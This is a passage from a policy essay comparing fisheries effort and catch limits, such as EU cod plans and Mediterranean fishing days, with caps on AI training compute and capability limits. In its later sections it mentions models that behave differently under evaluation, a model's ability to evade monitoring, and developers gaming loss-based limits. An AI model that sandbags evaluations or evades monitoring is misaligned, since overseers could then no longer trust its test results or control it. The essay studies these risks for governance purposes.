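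The plan's wording made the later cuts uncertain too. After 2010, F in the North Sea was to fall by "successive decrements of 10 %". STECF pointed out that permitted effort would fall below zero in 2017 if this meant ten percentage points of the 2008 level every year, but that about 31% would remain if it meant 10% of the previous year's level.

Boats fishing under the cod-avoidance provisions accounted for about a quarter of regulated effort in the North Sea and close to 70% in the Kattegat. In most cases nobody could show that the avoidance measures reduced fishing mortality by as much as was required in return for the extra effort. But in 2009 Denmark, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands didn't use the extra effort they had asked for, so their extra allowances can't explain why mortality stayed high that year.

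Full exemptions probably did little damage. By 2011, STECF had assessed 34 requests and only six had succeeded, and exempt boats took 5% or less of the cod in each area. The 1.5% test was still a poor one, because a boat can pass it when cod become scarce, or by catching more of other species without catching any less cod.

Retargeting may have mattered more. A skipper who loses a quarter of the year's fishing days can give up the worst trips first. Scientists used logbooks to recalculate the 2010 catches of Irish trawlers without the quarter of trips that earned the least for the effort involved. The cod catch fell by only 5% in the Irish Sea and 7% west of Scotland among boats that targeted cod, but by 23% among Irish Sea boats that caught cod while fishing for something else. Satellite tracking also showed Irish boats spending more time in places with medium or high densities of cod, the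 opposite of what the plan intended.

The limits on landings did not make up for this, because crews could legally throw back cod over their quota and keep fishing for haddock or other species. West of Scotland, boats using the larger mesh sizes discarded over 80% of the cod they caught in 2010, and the known catch was six to seven times the limit. A regulator who compared effort with landings would have badly underestimated how many cod the boats were killing.

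Creep could have contributed as well. Kraak and colleagues report that the North Sea fleet shrank but that larger, more powerful and more efficient boats came to make up a larger share of it. Kilowatt-days account for the extra power but not for the other improvements.

Creep has little effect over two years, though. If North Sea effort had fallen by the full 35% by 2010, each kilowatt-day had become 3% more effective every year, and nothing else had changed, F would have fallen by 31% (0.65 × 1.03² = 0.69). Creep at that rate would explain only about four percentage points of the 32-point gap between the planned fall and the actual one. Creep matters more over longer periods. At 3% a year, it would have raised F by 23% from 2003 to 2010 if effort had stayed constant.

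The forecasts that officials used to set the North Sea landing limits added to the problem. For each one, forecasters had to assume that F was falling on schedule in the current year, so they overestimated how many cod would be left for the next. ICES warned that the assumption was unlikely to hold, but officials based the limits on it anyway. Lower limits might not have saved many cod, since crews could have discarded more.

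### What the industry said, and where mortality did fall

Fishing companies on the EU's regional advisory councils disputed the assumed link between effort and mortality. They also complained that the gear groups were too rigid for boats that switched between fisheries, that the yearly percentages seemed arbitrary, and that the plan limited landings but ignored discards. In a survey of 14 North Sea vessel owners and operators, 12 said they had discarded fish because of the plan.

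The scientists agreed with much of this. They too found the link between effort and mortality unreliable, and they recommended limits on the whole catch, including discards. The industry's complaint that the effort limits were burdensome is believable, even though the limits hardly reduced mortality. Owners reported more time in port and difficulty keeping their crews.

The clearest improvement was in the Kattegat. STECF estimated the main trawl fleet's impact on cod there from where the boats fished, where the cod were and which nets they used. By 2010 this impact was 37% lower than in 2007, but the fleet's effort in kilowatt-days had not changed, so effort data alone would not have shown the improvement. In 2009 Denmark and Sweden had closed areas with many cod, and then let boats with selective gear into part of them.

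The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on how many cod escape from the selective gear. The total number of cod dying is also unclear. Estimates of F in the Kattegat in 2010 ranged from 0.1 to 1.1, depending on whether the model included unexplained losses. Even with discards and anglers' catches included, the known catch was less than half of the estimated total loss. The missing fish might have been caught illegally, or might have migrated or died naturally.

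In the North Sea, fishing mortality (F) was 20% lower in 2010 than in 2004, and most of that fall came before the kilowatt-day limits. The earlier days-at-sea limits may have helped, but boats were also leaving the fleet through scrapping schemes, so the effect of the limits alone is hard to estimate. In the eastern Baltic, which had its own plan, F fell as far as required. That was an easier case because boats there fished mainly for cod, Polish boats stayed in port for long periods, and enforcement improved.

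Effort limits seem to have worked better where cod were by-catch. Between 2003 and 2009, North Sea cod mortality followed the effort of trawlers fishing for Norway lobster and flatfish more closely than that of trawlers fishing for cod. This fits the Irish logbooks, since a crew looking for lobster has less reason to save its remaining days for the best cod grounds. But the comparison covers only seven years, and Kraak and colleagues say it needs more study.

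STECF also reviewed the European research project UNCOVER, which found that a large, rapid cut in mortality made a stock's recovery more likely. The effect of a small cut can be smaller than the uncertainty in a stock assessment. Several years may then pass without visible results, and support for further cuts may fade. The EU removed the kilowatt-day limits for cod in 2016 and turned to catch limits.

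### Fishing days in the western Mediterranean

Spain, France and Italy still limit fishing days under an EU plan for the western Mediterranean. Since 2020 the EU has been cutting the number of days allowed to trawlers that catch hake, red mullet, Norway lobster and several kinds of shrimp. STECF's *80th Plenary report* (2025) compares the 2024 limits with the days crews used. The area has two management units. One covers the waters off mainland Spain, the Balearic Islands and southern France, and the other covers the waters off Corsica, Sardinia and Italy's west coast.

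| Trawl fleet | Management unit | 2024 limit compared with days used |
|---|---|---|
| French | Spain and southern France | 49% higher |
| Spanish | Spain and southern France | 8% lower |
| French | Corsica and western Italy | 36% higher |
| Italian | Corsica and western Italy | 13% higher |

Three of the four limits therefore did not restrict the fleet as a whole in 2024, though some owners may have run out of days. Spanish boats exceeded their basic limit, perhaps because governments could grant extra days in return for conservation measures. The 2025 limits were all lower than the number of days crews used in 2024, so they should have more effect, unless extra days make up the difference.

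STECF also compared changes in effort with changes in F and found no consistent relationship for any type of gear. For some stocks, including hake off Spain and France, F tended to be lower when effort was lower. But when STECF looked at smaller areas separately, the relationships were generally weak and sometimes reversed. Differences in gear, season and local conditions may hide an effect, and so may retargeting. Between 2021 and 2024 the Spanish fleet's effort shifted offshore, but STECF thinks this was probably because smaller boats fished less, not because all the boats moved.

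Trawling hours in the Gulf of Lion, off southern France, fell by 27% between 2020 and 2024, and catch rates rose for red mullet and monkfish. The experts whose work STECF reviewed attributed the fall in effort mainly to the plan. That is possible, but by 2024 the French limit was well above the number of days used, and other changes may also have reduced trawling. France paid to scrap 14 vessels in 2022, and fuel took up a larger share of many fleets' revenue.

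The higher catch rates don't prove that there are more fish. Two seasonal closures in the gulf make the rates even harder to interpret, because the closures leave fish undisturbed for eight months of the year. Trawlers gather at the edges of the closed areas and move in when they open. The closures were meant to protect young hake, but about half of the hake in the catch is still below the legal minimum size because the nets' meshes are too small. STECF therefore wants stock assessments to confirm any improvement.

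In model projections, the 2025 measures would not bring every stock to its target by 2030. Spanish trawlers would have to cut their effort by about 63% to reach the target for Norway lobster off northern Spain in 2026. One group of trawlers around Sardinia would have to spend about 80% fewer days at sea. The models leave out how crews respond to restrictions, so even these cuts might not be enough.

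Extra days may also cancel the reductions. Under the 2026 rules, a country that permanently withdraws more than 10% of a fleet can increase its allocation of fishing days by 30%. Suppose 11 boats leave a fleet of 100 identical boats and the other 89 each get 30% more days. The smaller fleet then has about 16% more fishing days than before (89 × 1.3 = 115.7). STECF's *82nd Plenary Report* (2026) warns that effort could rise in this way.

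Countries can also earn days by closing waters deeper than 800 metres. Only 1.6% of trawling in the region took place at those depths between 2021 and 2024, according to vessel-tracking data, and boats can move to shallower grounds. STECF could not estimate whether the closure saves enough fish to justify the extra days. It also saw no scientific case for granting days twice to boats that carry two sizes of selective mesh, because the combined benefit is not the sum of the two separate benefits.

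### How many days a twin trawl is worth

If a boat changes from one trawl net to two, a regulator can adjust its days by a conversion factor:

conversion factor = landings per day with twin trawls / landings per day with a single trawl

A factor of 1.3 means that one day with twin trawls counts as 1.3 days with a single trawl. Italy wants to include twin trawls in the fishing-day limits for the Adriatic from 2027. Some boats used them there before the current plan began, but no country declared them when it started, so they have no allocation. STECF collected estimates of the factor from the Adriatic and elsewhere:

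| Area and period | Boat length | Conversion factor |
|---|---|---|
| Adriatic, 2016–2018 | 12–24 metres | 1.12 |
| Adriatic, 2016–2018 | 24–40 metres | 1.30 |
| Gulf of Lion, 2019 | 18–24 metres | 1.66 |
| Gulf of Lion, 2019 | 24–40 metres | 1.41 |
| Gulf of Lion, 2017–2023 | 18–24 metres | 1.28 |
| Gulf of Lion, 2017–2023 | 24–40 metres | 1.20 |
| Bay of Biscay, 2003 | 12–24 metres | 1.39 |

For larger boats in the Adriatic, the factor rose from 1.20 in 2016 to 1.40 in 2018. STECF suggested using 1.6, the highest Adriatic figure plus 0.2 for uncertainty, until newer data are available. An owner who gave up 1,000 single-trawl days would then get 625 twin-trawl days. If the true factor is 1.3, those 625 days equal about 810 single-trawl days, so fishing falls by 19%. If it is 1.66, fishing rises by 4%. Owners lose some fishing if the cautious figure is too high, but using it makes a large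 accidental increase unlikely.

A conversion factor, like the boat-length weights in the Pacific, does not correct for improvements that all boats share. The European Commission told STECF that single trawlers in the Adriatic landed 400 to 600 kilograms a day in 2017–2018 and over 700 in 2024. If twin trawlers' landings rose in proportion, the factor is still correct, even though boats with either gear now catch more per day.

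Nobody can check this yet, because the EU databases that STECF searched contain no twin-trawl effort or landings for the Adriatic, although logbooks show that twin trawlers were fishing there from 2016 to 2018. Their catches may be missing from the databases or recorded as single-trawl catches.

### What to compare under an AI cap

The same breakdown would work for a training compute cap:

effective computation = permitted operations × (used operations / permitted operations) × (effective computation / used operations)

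In AI, effective computation takes the place of F, so the regulator has to measure it separately from the operations developers report. The regulator could give new models a set of secret tests, then estimate how many operations base-year methods would have needed to reach the same scores.

Suppose a regulator lowers the cap to a third of its old level. The largest training run used half of the old cap and now uses all of the new one, so the number of operations it uses falls only to two thirds of what it was. If the tests show that effective computation has doubled, each operation achieves three times as much as before.

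Some of that threefold gain may not be creep. A developer may have let the model do more computation for each answer, built on an older model that the rules exempt, or left trial runs out of its report. The regulator could allow the same number of operations per answer in every test, record the training behind exempt models, and compare reported operations with its own records of chip use. Training small models with old and new methods would give a direct estimate of creep.

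A regulator worried about dangerous models could hardly leave some developers uncapped for comparison, but it could start measuring well before the cap takes effect and, where safety allows, introduce other restrictions at different times. Otherwise, if progress slows, it may not be able to tell whether the cause was the cap, a chip shortage or a ban on certain research.

Creep would probably explain much more of the result than it did for cod, because compute efficiency grows much faster than fishing power. The regulator should therefore base each new cap on the latest test results. If it assumed that the previous cut had worked, as the North Sea forecasts did, it could set the next cap several times too high.

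## When to limit the result instead of the input

A regulator who can't measure creep well enough to correct for it can limit the catch instead of the effort, as the European Union did for cod in 2016. Better boats then fill the limit sooner but don't raise it. Solved for effort, the catch equation gives the number of days the fleet needs:

E = C / (qD)

In the invented fishery, a catch limit of 10,000 tonnes lets the fleet take 20% of a 50,000-tonne stock. After ten years of 3% annual creep, the boats need about 7,440 days to catch that amount instead of 10,000. Owners save fuel and wages, and the fleet still takes 20% of the stock. The regulator can set the limit without knowing the rate of creep.

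Owners may still spend heavily on faster boats if the whole fleet shares one catch limit. As Melnychuk, Essington and colleagues explain in *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?* (2012), each crew keeps whatever it catches before the limit is reached, while the whole fleet bears the consequences of exceeding it. Many governments therefore divide the limit into catch shares, which give each owner a fixed fraction, so that no owner gains by hurrying.

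### What a catch limit costs

To set a catch limit, the regulator needs to know how many fish there are, and creep can distort that estimate. In the invented fishery, ten years of creep hid a fall in the stock from 50,000 to 37,200 tonnes. A regulator who relied on the logbooks would leave the catch limit at 10,000 tonnes, and the fleet would take 27% of the stock, the same share as under an uncorrected effort limit. A catch limit avoids this problem only if the stock estimate comes from an independent survey or if scientists correct the catch rates for creep.

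Another problem is that inspectors usually count fish when crews bring them ashore, so they can miss fish thrown overboard. Melnychuk and colleagues point out that where owners can't trade quota, they can't earn money from what they don't use, so crews try to use all of it and may throw the excess catch overboard. Trading helps because an owner who has caught too much can lease quota from one who has some left. Many catch share systems also let owners carry unused quota into the next year and penalise those who exceed it.

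Trading quota doesn't solve the problem of catching different species together, a problem that helped end the Faroese quotas after two years. For example, a crew might have quota for 100 tonnes of cod and 400 tonnes of haddock, but catch two tonnes of haddock for every tonne of cod. When it has used its cod quota, it has caught only 200 tonnes of haddock. It can stop fishing and leave half its haddock quota unused, or catch the other 200 tonnes and discard 100 tonnes of cod. If cod quota is scarce across the whole fleet, there is none to lease.

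### What happened to 345 fish stocks

Melnychuk and colleagues compared 345 stocks of 158 species in 11 regions between 2000 and 2004. They divided each year's catch by the quota, the exploitation rate by its target, and the biomass by its target. They counted a stock as heavily overfished if its average exploitation rate was more than one and a half times the target. Data on exploitation rates existed for 173 of the stocks:

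| Type of control | Stocks with exploitation data | Heavily overfished |
|---|---|---|
| Catch shares for over 75% of the catch | 55 | 9% |
| Catch shares for 25% to 75% of the catch | 24 | 17% |
| Fleet-wide quota | 67 | 13% |
| Effort control | 27 | 41% |

The 41% in the last row is weaker evidence against effort limits than it looks, because it represents only 11 stocks, and 21 of the 27 stocks under effort control were off the northeastern and mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Stocks there may have been overfished for reasons that had little to do with the choice of control, such as a long history of heavy fishing. Melnychuk and colleagues found that a stock's region had a stronger effect than any other factor they examined.

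They tried to separate the two in several ways. When they compared statistical models with different sets of variables, the type of control explained little about exploitation rates once a model included region and habitat. In a second analysis, they treated regions and habitats as random differences between groups of stocks, and found heavy overfishing more often under effort control than under catch shares, with fleet-wide quotas in between. They also paired stocks that had a similar chance of being under catch shares, given their region, habitat, size and history. Stocks under catch shares were again less likely to be heavily overfished, even when they left out stocks under effort control.

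None of these methods can fully make up for the lack of overlap. No region had at least ten stocks under effort control and ten under another type, so the rules could rarely be compared under the same government and in the same waters. The comparison of exploitation rates also left out fisheries that were closed during those years, so if overfishing under one kind of rule had forced a closure, that failure would not have counted against the rule.

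Effort control is also a mixed category that includes limits on the size of fish as well as limits on days at sea, and the study did not record whether regulators had corrected for creep. The results are therefore evidence about effort controls as governments ran them, and much weaker evidence about what a well-measured yearly correction could have achieved.

The clearest benefit of catch shares was that catches stayed closer to the quota from year to year. Biomass did not differ measurably between the types of control. Melnychuk and colleagues had expected the effect on biomass to be weakest, because biomass also depends on the weather and the survival of young fish, and because managers sometimes, for social reasons, set quotas higher than a stock can sustain. A fleet that stays within such a quota can still deplete the stock.

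### Lobsters and prawns

Western Australia's rock lobster fishery limited the number of pots, the baited traps that crews leave on the seabed. Better boats and navigation made each pot more productive, and regulators cut the number in use by 18% for the 1993–94 season to protect the breeding stock. Around 2008, very few young lobsters settled along the coast. Scientists count them every year, and the counts predict the catch three or four years later, so the regulators had time to respond. They cut fishing effort drastically, and by 2009–10 they were adjusting the effort rules to produce a catch of about 5,500 tonnes, roughly half the long-term average. The following season they limited the catch directly.

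The fishery was well suited to the change. It depends on one valuable species, so crews don't run out of quota for one fish while catching another. Crews can return unwanted lobsters to the sea alive, and counts of young lobsters give a forecast that doesn't depend on how good the boats are. Once owners had individual quotas, they could wait to fish until prices were high.

Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery planned the same change. According to Wang and Wang, individual quotas were due in 2012, and in one forecast they led to boats with about 20% more engine power in the long run. Under a quota, owners could have decided for themselves whether to install stronger engines. But the regulator eventually dropped the plan and kept limiting gear and fishing seasons.

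The decision is understandable because scientists had found no relationship between the number of adult banana prawns in one year and the number of young prawns in the next, so they had no reliable way to set a quota before the season. A quota set too low would make the fleet miss much of a good year, and one set too high wouldn't restrict anyone. Since 2006 the regulator has instead used catches during the season to decide when to end it. The season ran two weeks longer in 2007, and the regulator extended it again in 2008 and 2011.

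Tiger prawns were more predictable, but the right quota was still debatable. Estimates of the largest catch the two species could sustain ranged from about 3,100 to 4,700 tonnes a year, while the fleet had recently been catching about 1,250. Wang and Wang's estimate changed by only 4 tonnes when they lowered the assumed rate of creep for the years after 1992 from 2.5% a year to an average of 1.5%. But their estimate of the most profitable catch rose from about 3,100 to 4,300 tonnes when they stopped treating crew pay, licence fees and some other items as costs to society. A quota would have made creep less important, but the regulator would still have had to decide whose profit to maximise.

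### Using both limits

A regulator can also limit effort and catch together. The fleet then catches whichever amount is smaller:

catch = min(catch limit, q × E × D)

The effort limit protects the stock when the regulator overestimates it. If the invented stock holds only 25,000 tonnes but the regulator believes it holds 50,000, a catch limit of 10,000 tonnes lets the fleet take 40% of the fish. Adding a limit of 10,000 days reduces the catch to 5,000 tonnes, or 20%. After ten years of uncorrected 3% creep, those days would yield about 6,700 tonnes, or 27%. The effort limit has loosened, but it still prevents about two thirds of the overfishing, because the catch exceeds the 20% target by 7 percentage points instead of the 20 it would under the catch limit alone.

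Using both limits requires a second set of inspections. The EU's cod plans limited both fishing effort and landings, and they failed because crews could get around each limit separately.

### Limiting what an AI model can do

In AI, the closest equivalent of a catch limit is a limit on what a model can do. Better training methods let a developer reach that limit with less computation, but they don't raise it. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Tenobrus, who prefers limits based on a model's performance to limits on computation alone because much of the recent progress seems to come from compute efficiency.

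OpenAI has moved towards this kind of rule in stages. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for public oversight in proportion to capability, with few extra duties for most models at about the level of that time. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki went further and proposed common limits for all leading developers, based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity is another way to express the pretraining loss:

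perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI's models would cross that range in about 47 days, compared with about 11 months at the earlier pace. Developers would therefore have to agree on the limit and the milestone well beforehand.

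Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They argue that the rules must be shared because otherwise a cautious company falls behind, and mention that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

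Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the two do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, reads the proposal as a way of having no limits. This reading is too harsh on the idea but fair about its current state. Without a number and a milestone fixed in advance, companies could renegotiate each limit as they approached it.

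### A limit on a half-finished model

Kaplan's reply of 4 December welcomed the idea of shared measures but identified three weaknesses in using loss as a limit. The first is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, and this later training can make a model much more capable. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached a limit first, although it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

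A limit on loss is therefore only partly an output control, because it restricts an intermediate product. Developers can get more capability from the same loss by improving the later stages. GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points. This is technological creep measured per unit of loss instead of per operation.

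The industry's history suggests that the gap matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in that period. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that AI laws relied on larger pretraining runs being the main route to better models, just as companies were turning to other routes. A limit on loss would also rely on larger pretraining runs being the main route.

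Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Even honest developers would get different numbers, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have a lower loss per token and would seem closer to a limit. Suppose one model divides a text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and another divides the same text into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. The two models predict the text equally well, with a total loss of 175 each, but a limit of 0.60 per token would stop only the second.

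OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and a limit on loss per character would correct it. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its model's score on a particular set of text. A regulator could keep the text secret, as it could with other tests, but a developer might still make its model worse at a whole type of writing that the developer didn't care about. Similarly, a fishing crew can land less than it catches, so that its official figure stays within the limit even though its actual catch exceeds it.

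The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The EU's early cod rules similarly gave vessel owners a reason to fit nets with smaller meshes. Such limits can change how people work as well as how much they do, and the new methods may be more harmful.

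Kaplan would measure three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what loss misses, but they would be harder to turn into a single ceiling, because a model could be below the limit on one measure and above the limit on another. Regulators of mixed fisheries have the same difficulty when they set several quotas and must decide which one should stop the fishing.

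### Measuring activity, and who may look

A regulator could also limit what developers do with models they already have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computation. Anthropic offers these as measurements for the public, not as limits, but a regulator could set a ceiling on AI's share of the research. If governments worried mainly about AI improving itself without supervision, that ceiling would address the danger more directly than a ceiling on loss.

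It would also be hard to inspect. Anyone with a scale can weigh landed fish, but deciding how much of an experiment was an AI's work requires access to a company's records and a good deal of judgement. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal, and it thought much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree. A regulator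 enforcing a limit would need the right to see and keep such evidence itself.

### Finding out too late

Inspectors usually learn that a fleet has exceeded its catch limit only after the fish are dead. Capability tests have a similar delay, because a developer can't fully test a model before building it. By then employees may be using the model inside the company, or somebody may have stolen a copy. Under a cap on computation, a regulator can refuse permission before a training run begins.

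Loss is easier to limit than most capability measures because developers can measure it during pretraining and stop when it reaches the limit. Kaplan notes that it also helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but a forecast can't account for improvements in reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Tests of the finished model may fail too. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating them, and a model that behaves differently under evaluation could score below a limit that it would exceed in ordinary use.

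Creep also continues under a capability limit. Lorica notes that developers waiting at the limit can use the time to find better ways to train models. If compute efficiency triples each year, after two years they need only a ninth of the computation to build the strongest permitted model. If the limit then ended, the same chips would immediately give them nine times as much effective computation. Fleets under catch limits build up spare capacity too. The invented fleet that fills its quota in 7,440 days could catch a third more fish if enforcement lapsed and it went back to fishing 10,000 days.

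Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, considers this a basic flaw in limiting what models can do, and would rather cap computation or require a delay before developers use new models. His objection is strong if the limit is temporary, as OpenAI's proposal intends each one to be. It is a reason to combine a capability limit with a cap on computation. A falling cap would keep developers from accumulating so much unused capacity, and the capability limit would catch some of the gains that the cap's designers had underestimated.

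## How far the comparison between fishing and AI holds

The argument from fishing to AI has four premises:

1. When a rule limits an input, people get more out of each permitted unit every year.
2. A fixed limit therefore restrains them less every year.
3. Regulators can lower the limit to compensate, but they often act late, and the people under the limit dispute the cuts.
4. Computation under an AI cap resembles fishing effort in the respects that make the first three premises true.

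If all four hold, a cap on AI computation will loosen unless regulators keep lowering it, and they should expect trouble in doing so.

For AI, the first two premises don't depend on evidence from fisheries. Researchers have measured gains in compute efficiency directly, and it follows by arithmetic that a fixed limit on computation loosens as efficiency improves. Fisheries matter mostly to the third premise, because governments have decades of experience with limits on boats and fishing days and hardly any with limits on computation. The fourth premise therefore has to cover how regulators and companies behave as well as how technology improves. The evidence comes from a handful of fisheries, some of which scientists probably examined closely only because the limits were failing.

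### An earlier comparison

In *ICT within limits compared with fisheries within limits* (2024), the French computer scientist Olivier Ridoux proposed the European Union's fisheries policy as a model for computing. Ridoux is concerned about environmental damage, which keeps growing because people buy so much more equipment, even though engineers keep reducing the material and energy that each part of a chip needs. Ridoux would treat greenhouse gas emissions from computing like a catch limit, and the mass and electrical power of equipment like the tonnage and engine power of a fleet. A private computer, for example, might have to weigh less than a kilogram and draw less than 10 watts.

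A 10-watt computer draws 10 watts no matter how much it calculates, so efficiency gains don't undermine this limit on power use the way they would undermine a cap meant to restrict what AI can do.

Ridoux admires the EU for starting before it had a good solution and adjusting its rules as it learned. That account omits technological creep and is too favorable to the EU's limits, given the misreported engine power and the record of the cod plans. Ridoux acknowledges that visible results took a long time. Slow trial and error may be acceptable for an environmental limit, but a cap on AI computation that becomes three times looser each year leaves little time for it.

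### Creep in other technologies

Hoyle treats creep in fishing as ordinary technological progress, and gives good grounds for thinking that fishing can be a guide to other industries. One study that Hoyle cites examined 28 fields of technology and found a strong correlation between performance and time in every one. The rates of improvement differ greatly between fields, but a field that improves quickly tends to keep doing so.

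A team led by Anuraag Singh used patents to estimate yearly improvement in 1,757 technologies. More than 60% of them improve by less than 12.5% a year, according to a summary by ITIF (2020), an American think tank. Devices for removing hair and wrinkles improve most slowly, at 1.9% a year, and a type of network software improves fastest, at more than 200%. Fishing, at about 3%, is near the bottom. A threefold yearly gain in compute efficiency is a 200% improvement, which is close to the top. These positions are approximate because Hoyle describes the patent method as exploratory and performance means something different in each field.

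Almost all the fastest-improving fields depend on software. Hoyle gives two reasons why rates of improvement differ. The first is modularity. If the parts of a technology hardly affect one another, engineers can improve one without redesigning the rest. The second is how strongly performance responds to design changes. Both reasons also apply within fishing. Crews increasingly find fish with satellite data, sonar and statistical models, and purse seiners, which rely more on such technology, have improved faster than longliners.

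Fishing is therefore a fair guide to the direction of change in AI but a poor guide to its pace. The fisheries that corrected for creep faced gains of a few percent a year, so their success doesn't show that a regulator could keep up with gains of 200% a year.

### How improvements spread

A new fishing technique usually spreads one boat at a time. In 1995 a few Japanese boats fishing for southern bluefin tuna were trying single-strand nylon lines, and the rest of the fleet soon adopted them. Skippers also need practice, as they did with satellite navigation in the prawn fishery.

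Countries have struggled to copy a fishing method. *Imitation in European herring fisheries, c. 1550-1860* (Poulsen, 2016) describes 41 attempts by the neighbours of the Dutch to build a herring fleet like theirs. In 1623 Dutch fishermen accepted an invitation to settle in the Outer Hebrides, and the local people drove them away. An English company founded in 1677 used Dutch-built boats and Dutch crews, until the French navy seized six of its seven vessels. Most of the ventures were short-lived. War, bankruptcy and bad luck ended many of them, so the difficulty of the technique was only part of the problem.

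A training method, by contrast, is a set of instructions. Once a company publishes it, other developers can use it on chips they already own. A finished model spreads even more easily, because anyone with the file can copy it. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

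Two things slow the spread of methods in AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that leading developers keep some of their advances secret. And a method that helps a large training run may do little for a small one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, a decade of better methods may have reduced the computation needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better chips over ten years.

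Gradual adoption helps a fishery regulator. If a fifth of the fleet each year installs a device that raises catches by 12%, the fleet's fishing power rises by only about 2.4% a year, and analysts have several years to compare boats with and without the device. But if, within a month, every AI developer adopts a method that halves the operations needed, the effective cap doubles in that month.

### Fish run out, but computation doesn't

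Overfishing eventually makes fishing less rewarding and so discourages crews from going out, though this is a terrible way to limit fishing. Hoyle cites an estimate that the world's fleets caught fewer tonnes per unit of engine power and time in 2012 than in 1950, despite new technology, largely because there were fewer fish.

Training a capable model, unlike catching fish, leaves no less for the next developer. Success also attracts money. Epoch AI observes that spending on computation for AI rose more than a thousandfold while efficiency was improving rapidly. Some people explain this with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total use. Epoch AI warns against relying on that comparison, because using water more efficiently has often increased consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly saves drivers money.

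Epoch AI gives more weight to how well AI can replace other things that businesses pay for, above all labour. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of the American economy, and computing hardware about 0.6%. If AI could do most paid work, companies would have reason to spend up to a hundred times as much on computation. Under a cap, they would have a growing incentive to lobby for a higher limit or to evade the existing one. This makes the third premise more plausible for AI than for fishing.

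Good ideas may become harder to find, which would be a brake of a different kind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. But AI can also do some of the research on AI, whereas a better sonar doesn't help anyone invent the next one. The paper works out when this feedback would make progress accelerate by itself, without more researchers or more training computation:

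a × b × c > 1

Here a, b and c are elasticities. A 1% increase in research effort improves methods by a%, a 1% increase in the capability of AI models raises research effort by b%, and a 1% improvement in methods raises capability by c%. The paper puts a at about 1 and c at about 6.5, so b has to exceed about 0.15. In practice, a model one point better on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

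The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9%. The index has risen 16 points since early 2025, and over that period engineers at Anthropic came to report that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average is probably below 9%. But the average may hide a recent increase, and the paper describes the feedback as strengthening.

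The condition assumes that training computation stays constant, which makes it especially relevant to a cap. If AI research met the condition, compute efficiency would rise by a larger percentage each year, and a regulator who based every cut on the previous year's rate would fall further behind. No fishery has had to deal with this kind of acceleration. A shortage of computation for experiments could keep AI research from meeting the condition, so it matters whether the cap covers experiments.

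### Gradual losses and sudden harm

When a fleet takes 10% more fish than it should, the stock is somewhat smaller the next year, and the regulator can allow less fishing. The harm from exceeding a cap on AI computation may not be proportional to the excess. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as how well it predicts text, from its capabilities, such as whether it can solve programming problems. Performance improves smoothly with computation, but a capability may appear abruptly and is harder to predict. A small excess could therefore be harmless, or could produce the first model able to do something catastrophic.

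Fish stocks can also collapse with little warning. Poulsen (2008) recalls in *Dutch herring* that managers in the 1970s judged the North Sea herring stock partly by catch rates, which hyperstability kept high until just before the crash. By then, fishing had brought the stock close to extinction. Fishing and AI differ more in what a regulator can do afterwards. Australia's tiger prawns recovered within a few years of large cuts in effort, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has released it for download.

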